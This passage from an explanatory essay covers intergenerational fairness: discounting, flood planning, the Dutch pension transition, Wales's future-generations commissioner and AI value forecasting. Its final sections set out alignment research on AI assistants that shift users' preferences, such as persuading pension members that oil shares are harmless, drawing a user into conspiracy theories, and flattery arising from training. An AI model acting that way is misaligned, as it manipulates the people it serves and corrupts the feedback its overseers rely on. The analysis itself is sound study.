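| Average | 3.95 | 4.05 | 10 | 8.97 |

In 2026 the authority narrowly decides to wait for the large terminal, but in 2046 it clearly prefers the small one, even though the impatient group always wanted the small terminal and the patient group always wanted the large one. The authority's preference changes because in 2026 the impatient group discounts both terminals so heavily that the difference between them barely affects the average. That group's preference gets stronger as 2046 approaches. The average switches to the small terminal in 2032, fourteen years before either terminal could open, so the authority might sign contracts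 for the large terminal and then pay to cancel them.

In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that this problem is general. They considered people who share a single stream of benefits and each discount the future at a constant rate. If the rates differ at all, any method of combining their preferences will be inconsistent over time unless it can override a unanimous preference or simply follows one person. Voting does not help, since any voting rule that does not let one person decide everything can produce cycles, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

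In their earlier laboratory experiment, published in 2014, people chose on behalf of groups whose members differed in patience. About three-quarters of these planners favoured the present in the way the port authority does, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

The theorem also assumes that the group combines its members' preferences in the same way at every date, as Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal pointed out in 2018. The authority could be consistent if in 2046 it still judged everything from the standpoint of 2026. It would then multiply each group's preferences by that group's discount factor over twenty years, 0.12 for the impatient group and 0.67 for the patient one. This would give the patient group 85% of the influence, so the authority would choose the large terminal. But impatient residents would have good reason to object, especially those born after 2026. For them this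 would be a new form of the dead hand, because the authority would be giving them much less than an equal say to honour a calculation made before they were born.

### Two proposals for agreeing on a rate

Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke's *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (2018) instead weakens the requirement to respect unanimous preferences, so that it applies only when everyone in every generation agrees. A planner can then discount at one constant rate, and so be consistent, while giving some weight to every individual. But if the project lasts long enough, the planner must generally be more patient than the most patient person. In the port example, the planner's yearly discount factor would have to be above 0.98.

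The planner would be more patient than anyone it serves, which may look strange. This happens because someone in 2026 cares somewhat about 2086, while the people of 2086 care about it fully, as their own present. A planner who counts both groups directly therefore gives 2086 more weight than anyone in 2026 would. That is a good argument for a sea wall whose benefits go mainly to people not yet born. It is less satisfying for an impatient resident, whose preferences formally count but who would never get the small terminal.

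Millner's *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020) shows that planners who disagree about ethics will all agree on the discount rate for the very long run if each accepts that they might later be persuaded of another view and gives some weight to future welfare as judged by that view. Suppose one planner uses a yearly discount factor of 0.90 and another uses 0.98, and each sees a 5% chance every year of adopting the other's view. In a simple version of the model, both should use a factor of about 0.953 for the distant future, which is equivalent to a discount rate of 4.9% a year.

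Feng and Ke's planner is consistent over time but more patient than everyone alive. Millner's planners agree about the distant future but disagree about the next few years, and they may change their plans as distant dates come closer. The conflict in the port example remains under both proposals, but it becomes a question of whose patience should count. Feng and Ke's answer is to count later generations directly, which fits better with the idea that a public body serves them too.

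### The same problem in AI systems

An AI system that plans for several groups faces the same difficulty. Developers often train such systems to maximise a reward, a number that scores each step. In the standard method the reward is Markovian: it depends only on the current situation, the action and what happens next. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved from a set of plausible conditions that no reward of this kind can combine several objectives if each has its own discount rate, so the system has to take some account of the past.

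Pitis's solution needs only one extra number for each objective. In the port example, a system could store two weights that are equal in 2026 and fall to 0.12 and 0.67 by 2046. It would then carry out the original plan for the large terminal. Without the stored weights, it would recalculate the average each year and abandon the plan in 2032. The mathematics does not show which approach is fairer to the residents of 2046. Developers choose between them when they write software that either stores the weights or does not, even if they never consider the question.

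*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) suggests that a system can serve different people at different times instead of satisfying everyone with each decision. Its example is an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, the assistant counts how often each friend has eaten the kind of food they like and multiplies the counts together. With two friends, five dinners each scores 25, while nine for one and one for the other scores 9, so the assistant has a reason to alternate between them, which requires it to remember past dinners.

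Taking turns could work for a port authority's yearly maintenance budget, but not for its terminal, which it will build only once. If the turns are thirty years apart, many of the people who gave way the first time will not be there for their turn.

### The value of waiting to learn

A standard present-value calculation compares doing a project now with never doing it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this is a mistake when the project is irreversible and the planner expects to learn more. Postponing the project keeps both options open, and the standard calculation leaves out the value of that flexibility.

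Suppose the port authority's terminal would permanently bury a salt marsh. Counting everything, including the loss of the marsh, the terminal will be worth £60 million if trade grows and will lose £40 million if it does not. The two outcomes are equally likely, and by 2036 the authority will know which has happened. Building now has an expected value of £10 million, so the project passes the usual test. But if the authority waits, it can avoid the £40 million loss by building only if trade has grown. It would then have an even chance of gaining £60 million in ten years, which is worth £22.3 million today at a 3% discount rate.

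Waiting would be worth only £7.4 million if the authority learned nothing and built the terminal in 2036 anyway. The difference of £14.9 million is what economists call quasi-option value, the benefit of being able to act on what one learns. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so an authority that cared only about the average outcome would still do better to wait.

Delay can also cost money and cause irreversible losses. If waiting ten years cost the town more than £12.3 million in lost trade, the authority should build now. A city that postpones a sea wall to learn more about sea levels may flood in the meantime, and people may drown. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports whichever choice keeps more options open, which may mean building something quickly. Freeman and Groom recommend calculating the value of options explicitly where a decision could cause an extinction or lock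 society into one course, because no adjustment to the discount rate handles such cases well.

The same reasoning applies when the authority is unsure what people will value, as in the coastal town's choice between its marsh and a promenade. But here it applies only if the authority accepts that later residents' values should guide the decision. A planner who thinks the town's judgment will soon get worse has a reason to build the terminal now, or to protect the marsh permanently, just as a donor might try to bind future trustees.

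### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defence plan, Thames Estuary 2100, applies the idea that waiting has value. The Environment Agency published it in 2012 to protect about 1.4 million people from tidal flooding for the rest of the century. The planners expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but tested their options against a rise of up to 2.7 metres. Building for 2.7 metres would probably waste a great deal of money, but defences built only for 90 centimetres might fail.

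The agency therefore set out several sequences of measures instead of committing to a single design. The measures included improvements to the existing Thames Barrier and a new barrier further downstream, and the agency worked out how much sea-level rise each sequence could handle. In the meantime, it maintains and raises the existing defences and asks local authorities to keep land free for later works. The drawback of keeping these options open is that nobody can build houses on that land.

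Planners set the date for a decision by estimating when the present defences will stop being good enough and subtracting the time needed to replace them. Suppose a barrier can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and replacing it will take thirty years. If the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, the barrier will last sixty years and the city has thirty years to choose a replacement. If it rises by 15 millimetres a year, the barrier will last forty years and the city has only ten. A 50% faster rise cuts the time to decide by two-thirds, so the plan needs regular monitoring.

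The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences, development on the flood plain and public attitudes to flood risk. It reviews them every five years and the whole plan every ten. The first full review led it to move the raising of defences in central London from 2065 to 2050 and to bring forward the deadline for choosing what will replace the barrier. Because public attitudes are one of the indicators, the plan allows for changes in what Londoners want.

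Every review is also an opportunity to put off an expensive project, and the port example suggests that a planner who averages people's preferences will be tempted to do so. In 2026 it is easy to agree that Londoners should pay for a new barrier in the 2050s. As the bill gets closer, the preferences of impatient taxpayers will weigh more heavily, and a further delay may look attractive even if the sea has risen exactly as expected. A plan can reduce this risk by requiring anyone who wants to change a date to show which indicator has departed from its forecast. If none has, the delay only passes the bill and a greater risk of flooding to later residents.

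## How can younger and future people be given a say?

The Environment Agency can bring its dates forward if the sea rises faster than expected, but the Londoners who will depend on the next barrier for longest are too young to take part in the agency's reviews, or not yet born. Institutions have tried three ways to give such people a say: dividing assets so that each cohort has its own share, appointing someone to speak for those who can't take part, and trying to predict what they will want.

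### Dividing a Dutch pension fund between ages

Dutch pension funds are partway through dividing most of their roughly €1.7 trillion among their members. Until recently, each fund kept one pool of assets and aimed to pay everyone a pension linked to salary. Gérard (2019) explains in the IMF working paper *Reform Options for Mature Defined Benefit Pension Plans* that years of low interest rates and an ageing membership intensified arguments over which generation was subsidising which. Pensioners resented missing their inflation increases, while younger members feared the money would run out before they retired.

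Under the old pricing, younger members also subsidized older ones. Everyone paid the same percentage of salary and earned the same amount of pension for it. But €1,000 paid in at 25 grows to about €3,460 by age 67 if it earns 3% a year, while €1,000 paid in at 60 grows to only €1,230. Members overpaid when young and got the money back when old, as long as the system lasted.

A law in force since July 2023 replaces the shared promise with personal pots, whose value moves with investment returns. It also ends the uniform pricing, so people in mid-career lose the subsidy just as they were about to benefit from it. Funds can use part of their assets to compensate them. All schemes must follow the new rules by 1 January 2028.

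The hardest step is dividing the existing pool. *Toezicht pensioentransitie 2026* (2026), a report by DNB, the Dutch central bank and the funds' supervisor, stresses that the division is irreversible. Under the standard method, a member's pot starts from the value of the pension they have already earned, and the fund then shares out any surplus. By default, it spreads the resulting increase over ten years to imitate the old system's gradual rises.

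That technical setting determines how much each generation gets. For example, a fund might have a surplus of €30 million, pensioners who will draw €10 million a year for the next ten years, and younger members who will draw €100 million in total after that. If every payment rises by the same percentage at once, each group gets an extra €15 million, ignoring interest. If the fund instead phases in the rise over ten years, with a tenth of it in the first year, two tenths in the second and so on, the pensioners get about €10.6 million extra and the younger members €19.4 million.

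Several boards chose a period shorter than ten years, which shifts money to older members. Some wanted to make up for years when pensions had not kept pace with prices, but DNB found that they had not always counted the catch-up increases pensioners had already received. DNB says that even the ten-year rule tends to shift value from young to old in funds with large surpluses. According to the pensions magazine IPE, DNB told many funds to move capital from pensioners to younger members, and some funds postponed the change partly because of its criticism.

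DNB also objected to how funds measured fairness. Many relied on each age group's expected pension, which can rise simply because the new scheme takes more risk with young people's money. DNB made them also calculate the market value of what each group gains or loses, which shows whether the division itself has favoured anyone.

### The risks that separate pots cannot share

Savers with personal pension pots give up a kind of insurance. If shares fall by 30% the year before a teacher retires, a collective fund can spread the loss over all its members, including people who will join during the next twenty years. Those later members would also share the gains from booms. *Collective versus individual pension schemes*, a discussion paper from the Dutch policy bureau CPB, points out that people otherwise have no way to trade with generations not yet born.

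Sharing gains and losses with the unborn works in their favour only if the board keeps part of the fund's gains for them as reliably as it passes on its losses. But the people who would benefit from breaking that rule are the ones present when the board decides. If an earlier board leaves a deficit, newcomers to a compulsory scheme still have to join.

The Dutch law keeps some sharing through a "solidarity reserve", which can top up pots after bad years. Balter, de Jong and Pelsser calculate in *Risk Sharing within Pension Schemes* that such a reserve can come close to the best possible sharing between generations if the fund invests it in sufficiently risky assets. But funds often take the initial reserve from everyone and use it mainly to protect pensions already in payment. DNB warns that young members may lose from this, because they pay in now and the reserve may be gone when they retire.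 The law limits direct contributions to 10% of savings, but van Bilsen, Mehlkopf and van Stalborch found in *Intergenerational transfers in the new Dutch pension contract* that about another 30% of a young worker's savings can pass into the reserve later, through a levy on investment gains.

By June 2026, 32 funds with about 53% of all members had switched and 108 had not, according to EY's *Wtp Transitiemonitor* (2026), a progress report for the Dutch government. *Miljoenen Nederlanders krijgen mogelijk fors hoger pensioen in 2027* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that another 37 funds, with 7.7 million members, plan to switch on 1 January 2027. They include ABP, the civil servants' fund, which is the country's largest. *Dutch pensions could rise by up to 25% for 2 million retirees* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives an estimated rise of 12% to 25% for their pensioners, depending on markets in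 the last weeks of the year. These increases are popular, but they don't show whether younger members have received a fair share, because a 30-year-old's share goes into a pot that she will not draw on for decades.

The reform divides money more than control over decisions. Funds still choose the investments, and must match the risk to what surveys and other evidence suggest members want and can bear. A 28-year-old will usually hold more shares than a 68-year-old, but in most cases won't decide whether those include shares in oil companies.

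### Letting savers direct their votes

Investment managers have started to split their shareholder votes according to investors' preferences. BlackRock since 2022 and Vanguard since 2023 have let some investors choose a voting policy, for example one that follows each company's board or one that favours environmental proposals. The manager then applies that policy to the investor's portion of the fund's shares. If a fund owns a million shares in an oil company and savers with 30% of the fund's money choose the environmental policy, the manager casts 300,000 votes under that policy and 700,000 under others. This stops a majority of investors from using the minority's savings to promote the majority's moral views.

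It does less for the young. Votes are proportional to savings, so a 60-year-old with £200,000 in the fund has twenty times as many as a 25-year-old with £10,000, although the younger saver will live with the results for longer. Savers who never choose a policy leave their votes with the manager, and people who will join in 2040 have no votes. The company also has to make a single decision for all its shareholders, such as whether to build a new pipeline.

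A flood barrier is harder still to divide, because everyone behind it gets the same protection. Norfolk's engineers cannot build a 16.5-foot concrete wall for the residents who want it and keep the view open for their neighbours. A city can at least divide the cost by borrowing over sixty years, so that residents in the 2080s pay part of it through their taxes. That may be fairer than charging it all to taxpayers in the 2030s, but it gives later residents no say in where the wall goes.

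### The Welsh commissioner

When people must share one decision, someone can at least speak for those who are absent. Wales created the first national commissioner for future generations under a 2015 law. The law sets national well-being goals, requires public bodies to pursue them, and lists five "ways of working", one of which is to consider the long term (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Welsh parliament). The commissioner and the Auditor General share the job of checking that public bodies comply.

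The commissioner can give advice, review how a public body takes account of the long term, and recommend changes. The body must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or decides on an alternative. It must also publish its response. The commissioner cannot block a decision or fine anyone.

The office's best-known success may be the cancellation of a motorway around Newport, which the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. But the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the cost and the environmental damage when he cancelled it in 2019, and he might have done so without her opposition.

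Most other assessments of the law's first decade are critical. In March 2026 a Senedd committee found that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures before long-term thinking, that few people had heard of the law, and that the law lacks the power to hold those bodies to account (*Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026). The committee wants the government to reform the law before the 2030 election. The present commissioner, Derek Walker, told the BBC he was "frustrated at progress" (*Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*). Mick Antoniw, a former minister who helped to scrutinise the original bill, thinks it was a mistake to give the commissioner so few powers and warned that the law could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", according to the Caerphilly Observer.

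This record suggests that a duty to consider the future changes little when public bodies face a penalty for overspending this year but none for neglecting that duty. It does not prove that the law failed, because nobody can say how Welsh councils and hospitals would have behaved without it.

### Who can dismiss a spokesperson for the unborn?

Giving the commissioner more power would also make it a bigger problem that future people have no say in who holds the job. Elected politicians can claim to speak for voters because voters chose them and can remove them. People who will be born in 2070 had no part in choosing Walker. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* (2015) lets Welsh ministers dismiss a commissioner who is unfit for the job or is unable or unwilling to do it. Only ministers can remove the commissioner, and their decisions are among those the commissioner is supposed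 to criticise.

A spokesperson can also pass off personal opinions as those of unborn people, who cannot object. For example, one commissioner might claim that future people want new railways, while another claims that they want less public debt.

Defenders can reply that the law already lets people be represented by someone they did not choose. Parents act for infants, and an English court can appoint someone to represent unborn beneficiaries in a dispute over a trust. Without such representatives, nobody would argue for these people. Others can also check a representative's work against the interests at stake. A judge cannot consult an unborn grandchild, for example, but can still tell that she would be worse off if the trustees squandered the capital.

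This reply is convincing for basic interests, such as dry houses and a solvent pension fund, but much less so for the choice between railways and lower debt. It supports a spokesperson who can demand figures, compel a public answer and perhaps force a delay, but not one who can overrule an elected council on a question that future people will themselves disagree about. On that view, Wales was right to withhold a veto from the commissioner, but it could still grant stronger powers to make public bodies explain themselves.

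### Will present people vote to leave something behind?

If most living people would willingly protect later generations, a spokesperson may matter less than a good voting rule. *Cooperating with the future* (2014), by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, tested this with a game. The researchers recruited Americans online and put them into groups of five, with each group representing a generation. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20, for a bonus of up to a dollar. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

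When people decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of ten units, but a few greedy players ruined most games. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four still had a pool to pass on, and none had one by the fourth group. In another 20 games, the players voted instead. Each person proposed an amount, and everyone received the middle of the five proposals. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

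Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose restrained people take 10 units and greedy people take 20. In a group of five, a single greedy person brings the total to 60, which destroys the pool. If 68% of people are restrained, a random group has a 15% chance of having no greedy members, but an 81% chance of having a restrained majority. Voting also raised the share of people who proposed 10 units or fewer to 88%, perhaps because they no longer feared that someone else would make their sacrifice pointless. At that rate, about 99% of groups would have a restrained majority.

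The vote had to bind everyone to work. In another version, three players followed the middle of their own three proposals while the other two took what they liked. In simulations of longer games based on the players' actual choices, 1.5% of pools lasted fifteen generations under this arrangement, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. This result is discouraging for funds and cities that show restraint while others do not.

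Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the game with 415 people and a stricter limit of 40 units. Groups refilled the pool 87.5% of the time with voting and 16.7% without it. When the researchers told players only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, 84.6% of groups refilled the pool with voting and 23.1% without it. The experiment was small, with ten pools in each version, but the effect is too large to attribute to chance. Hauser worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent of the first.

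These experiments show that voting can protect later generations when most present voters already want to protect them. Later groups had no vote, so if three of the five voters had been greedy, the same rule would have destroyed the pool and forced the other two to join in. The stakes were also tiny, and everyone knew that later groups would want money. A pension board also differs because it decides on members' behalf. Balmford and colleagues cite earlier research in which elected representatives left less for the future than the people who chose them might have hoped, so a good result from direct voting may not carry over to boards.

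### Speaking for the residents of 2060

Researchers in Japan have tested whether giving later generations a voice changes what a group decides. In their approach, called future design, some participants play the role of people who will live later. In a game Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues reported in 2017, groups of three chose between more money for themselves and an option that left more for the groups after them. Without a spokesperson, 28% of groups chose the option that protected later groups. When one of the three members was assigned to speak for later generations, 60% did.

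The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried something similar with real policies. Some groups of residents discussed the town's future as themselves, and others imagined living there in 2060. The groups imagining 2060 were more willing to support slow and difficult projects.

The increase from 28% to 60% is large, but part of it may come from participants doing what the experimenter seemed to want. Someone assigned to speak for future generations knows what the researchers hope to hear, and so do the other two group members. A real town would also have to keep up the exercise through years of budget meetings where other groups argue for spending now.

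The method can make people pay more attention to 2060, but it can't show them what residents will value then, because a Yahaba resident who imagines that year still has the opinions of someone alive today. This matters little for a water main, since people in 2060 will need water. But in the coastal town that must choose between a promenade and a salt marsh, residents who played the people of 2086 would probably divide much as they do now.

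### Can a language model forecast values?

Some researchers hope AI can supply the missing information about later people's views. In value forecasting, a language model predicts how people's moral and political opinions will change. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, tested this on the General Social Survey. Ghenis gave the model results up to 2010 and checked its predictions for 2024 against the actual results. The table shows four of the sixteen questions.

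| Opinion | 2010 result | Model's forecast for 2024 | 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country spends too little on the environment | 57% | 60% | 66% |
| The country spends too little on health | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |

Across all sixteen questions, the model's predictions were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast that assumed no change. The model predicted the direction of change correctly on fifteen of the sixteen.

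This test was easier than it looks because the model had learned from text written up to September 2021, so it could have read about most of the changes it was supposed to predict. Ghenis therefore ran a fairer test with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training ended before the 2024 results existed. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, and GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024. The actual figure was 55%, so repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error.

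GPT-4o had done little more than extend the earlier trend. Support had grown by 20 points in the eleven years to 2021, and three more years at that pace would have taken it to about 67%. Part of the fall may not be real, because the survey had started to collect more of its answers online, where people may be franker. One wrong forecast on one question is also weak evidence about forecasting in general. But a trustee most needs warning of reversals, which a model that extends past trends will not predict.

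Newer AI models forecast events much better than older ones. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from the summer of 2026, and the two teams tied statistically. Those questions resolved within months, so the comparison does not test forecasts over decades. Forecasters can learn from hundreds of results a year when they predict next month's events, but they must wait thirty years for a single result when they predict the values of 2056. Testing models on past surveys is a poor substitute because each new model has been trained on more of the answers.

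Models' ability to imitate people alive today also doesn't help much with future people. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) gave pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broad sample of Americans, and asked which life they would rather have. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. A pension fund might use such a model to draft better survey questions for its present members. But the model was not trained on anything written by the fund's members in 2056, who may want something different.

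### Eight centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used history to test systems over much longer periods. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and other texts written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two language models on that century's texts to represent the people of the time. They asked each model thousands of moral questions and summarised its answers as 19 numbers, which measure such things as how strongly the answers oppose deception.

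An AI system moves through these centuries in order and learns from the answers given in each. In the first task, it must keep up with changing values. In the second, it scores higher the closer its own values come to those of later centuries. In the third, it can also influence the simulated people.

Qiu and colleagues compared systems that followed each century's current values with systems that projected past changes forward. Projection had no consistent advantage, even on the second task, which they had designed it for. With one common training method, the best projecting system scored 29.5 and the best follower 23.3. With another, the follower scored slightly higher, 31.7 to 31.3. They call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

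The historical models are also questionable evidence of past values. Qiu and colleagues built them by further training Llama 3, a modern model already trained on much of the internet, so even the 13th-century model's training data included Enlightenment ideas. They acknowledge that the models seem to reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Nearly all the historical texts are in English, and the early ones come from the few people who could write, so they probably leave out what serfs thought of serfdom.

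### What would a correct forecast justify?

Even a perfect forecast of people's preferences would not settle what to do. Suppose the trustees of the invented pension fund knew in 2025 that 62% of members in 2045 would want to sell the oil shares, while only 42% of current members did. The trustees would have little reason to sell immediately, because the members in 2045 could sell the shares themselves. The forecast would matter much more if the trustees were about to buy a stake in an oil pipeline that they could not sell before 2055.

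Some people would give forecasts more authority than this because they think later values tend to be better. For example, Americans who supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972 would have been right to adopt their grandchildren's view early. ProgressGym's second task makes the same assumption. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral because it does not specify the direction of progress, but the scoring counts whatever people came to believe later as an improvement.

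Some historical cases are awkward for that assumption. By the early 1930s, about thirty American states had passed laws for the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit. A forecaster who had watched those laws spread for twenty-five years could reasonably have predicted that the next generation would approve of them even more. Following that prediction would have been equally wrong whether or not it came true.

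A predicted change in people's views deserves more weight when we know why it will happen. If members turn against an investment because they have learned that it poisons rivers, trustees who already have the evidence should act on it without waiting for members to change their minds. But a change caused by a recession or a clever advertising campaign is no evidence of what is right. Ghenis argues that forecasts should inform democratic debate, but that using them to override people's present choices would be paternalistic.

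Ghenis also recommends that forecasters report a range of outcomes and say what conditions each one depends on. In the invented fund, support for selling in 2045 could be 62%, or only 45% if members grow more cautious with age. If the trustees were given only a single forecast of 54%, they would see a narrow majority for selling, but the range shows that either side could win. That is a good reason to avoid buying anything that the members of 2045 could not sell.

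## What if the AI system itself changes what people want?

A forecast of what members will want in 2045 is much less useful if the system that makes it can also change what they want. An assistant that members consult about their pensions every month for twenty years could easily change their preferences, even if nobody designed it to.

Suppose the invented pension fund gives its members such an assistant, and the developers train it to make members more satisfied with the fund's investments. In 2025, 420 of the 1,000 members want the fund to sell its oil shares. The assistant cannot sell shares, but it can talk to members. If it persuades 200 of the 420 that the shares are harmless, the proportion content to hold them rises from 58% to 78%. The next survey will record this as what members want, and trustees who follow it will be acting on opinions the assistant changed.

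### One person with changing values

People had to judge such changes long before AI. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) considers someone deciding whether to have a first child. The usual advice is to imagine life with and without a child, and choose whichever seems better. Decision theory, the mathematical account of rational choice, makes this precise. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the total for each action, and choose the action with the highest total.

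Paul argues that people without children cannot supply the values, because nobody knows what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one. They are like Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary learns what red looks like only when she first sees it.

Having a child also changes what many parents care about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and changes their core preferences. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) gives the example of an offer to become a vampire. The vampires you consult all recommend it, but becoming a vampire may have changed what they want, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence for someone still human.

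Critics reply that people can know quite a lot in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's argument that caring for a much younger sibling gives someone evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind argues that imagining parenthood differs from imagining an evening of babysitting only in difficulty. Paul replies to Harman that a person with enough experience of that sort has already been through the transformation. This reply preserves Paul's definition, but it means that fewer choices are transformative than first appear to be.

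Better information would not remove the other half of the problem. A woman might know for certain that she would love being a parent and also know that she now prefers a life without children. She would still have to decide whether to count her current preference or the one she would have as a parent.

Pettigrew thinks that a person should choose as if they were a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The value of an option is a weighted average of the values those selves give it. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to emigrate. Each of her selves scores emigrating and staying out of ten, and the future self who scores each option is the person she would become if she chose it.

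| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Average with weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emigrate | 3 | 4 | 9 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Stay | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

The main objection is that the answer depends on the weights, and it is hard to say what would make one set correct. Here, moving a tenth of the weight from the past to the future reverses the decision. In a project description for the University of Bristol, Pettigrew expected to spend most of the book on how to set the weights. The scores also need a common scale. If emigrants rate everything two points more generously, the 9 is equivalent to a 7, and the nurse should stay whichever set of weights is used.

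The averaging rule also favours choices that would make someone easier to please. This matters more when somebody else arranges the choice. Governments and companies sometimes "nudge" people, steering them towards an option without forbidding the others. One test of a nudge is whether those people approve of it. In a later article, Pettigrew discusses an objection to this test from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who worry that people may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. An assistant that talks to someone every day has far more opportunities to change their values than an official who designs a form.

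### Which version of the user should an assistant serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed what this problem means for AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Its developers have to decide whether it should follow her earlier instruction or her later one.

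The decision is harder if the assistant helped change Alice's mind. If the developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she first gave the instruction.

Engineers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which sets out the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a variable, θ (theta), for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge a step, including their preferences, beliefs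 and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same events can have a different total score under each θ, so developers cannot say which policy is best until they decide which scores to add up.

In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would now score the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. If the system counts each step by Bob's opinion at the time, the total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

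The numbers alone don't show that this is wrong. Someone might hate their first physiotherapy session and be glad of every later one, and their scores could be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a developer sometimes cannot determine which influence is good from the mathematical structure of a problem. They compare eight objectives that a developer might choose.

| Objective | Whose opinion counts | Main weakness |
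|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Gives the system a reason to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Ignores all earlier objections, so it invites even more influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Entrenches early preferences, and may still change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and may still change them |
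| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and some influence takes only one step |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody must choose it, and the system may still move the person away from it |
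| Unambiguous desirability ("ParetoUD") | Every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than with no system | Often allows only inaction |

Under the initial-reward objective, a system can still have a reason to change people, even though it gains nothing from their later approval. In a story adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original opinion counts.

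Myopic reward fails for a different reason. A system that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to show a sensational headline, which gets a click immediately but later makes readers trust the website less. Planning further ahead removes that incentive but creates an incentive to convert Bob, so no planning period is safe in every case.

Developers already use methods that resemble some of these objectives. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks are close to real-time reward, because each click records the user's opinion at that moment. Many developers train language models on people's comparisons of finished answers, a method Carroll and colleagues liken to final reward. They suggest this may help explain why such models flatter users.

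Consulting people again may not correct the problem. If a system keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist until the next consultation, he will ask for more conspiracy theories. An order to survey a fund's members every five years therefore gives less protection if they have spent those years talking to the system whose instructions they are reviewing.

The test of unambiguous desirability would protect the fund's members much better. The assistant could correct a mistake in a member's pension forecast, because she would benefit whatever she thought about oil. It could not talk her out of her objection to oil shares or persuade her colleague to object to them. But the test could also stop the assistant from telling members that a company they admire has poisoned a river, if some version of them would rather not know.

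Carroll and colleagues suggest that the same framework could describe a group whose combined preferences change. A pension fund would be a complicated case because the group's preferences change as younger generations replace older ones, even when the system does nothing.

### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this work but reject the idea that inaction is the natural standard. Inaction always passes the test of unambiguous desirability, so a cautious developer would often end up recommending it. They think that influence is unavoidable and often good, as it is in teaching. A system should therefore pursue its best estimate of people's well-being within five limits:

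- It should not create conflict between a person's passing wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- It should not move their preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

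The limit on factual beliefs is a useful addition because it would let the assistant tell members about the poisoned river but forbid it to mislead them about oil. The last limit resembles the argument for leaving the coastal town its salt marsh. The test of looking back has the same weakness as final reward, since a system can earn approval by changing the person who gives it. The test therefore depends on the limit on how far preferences may change.

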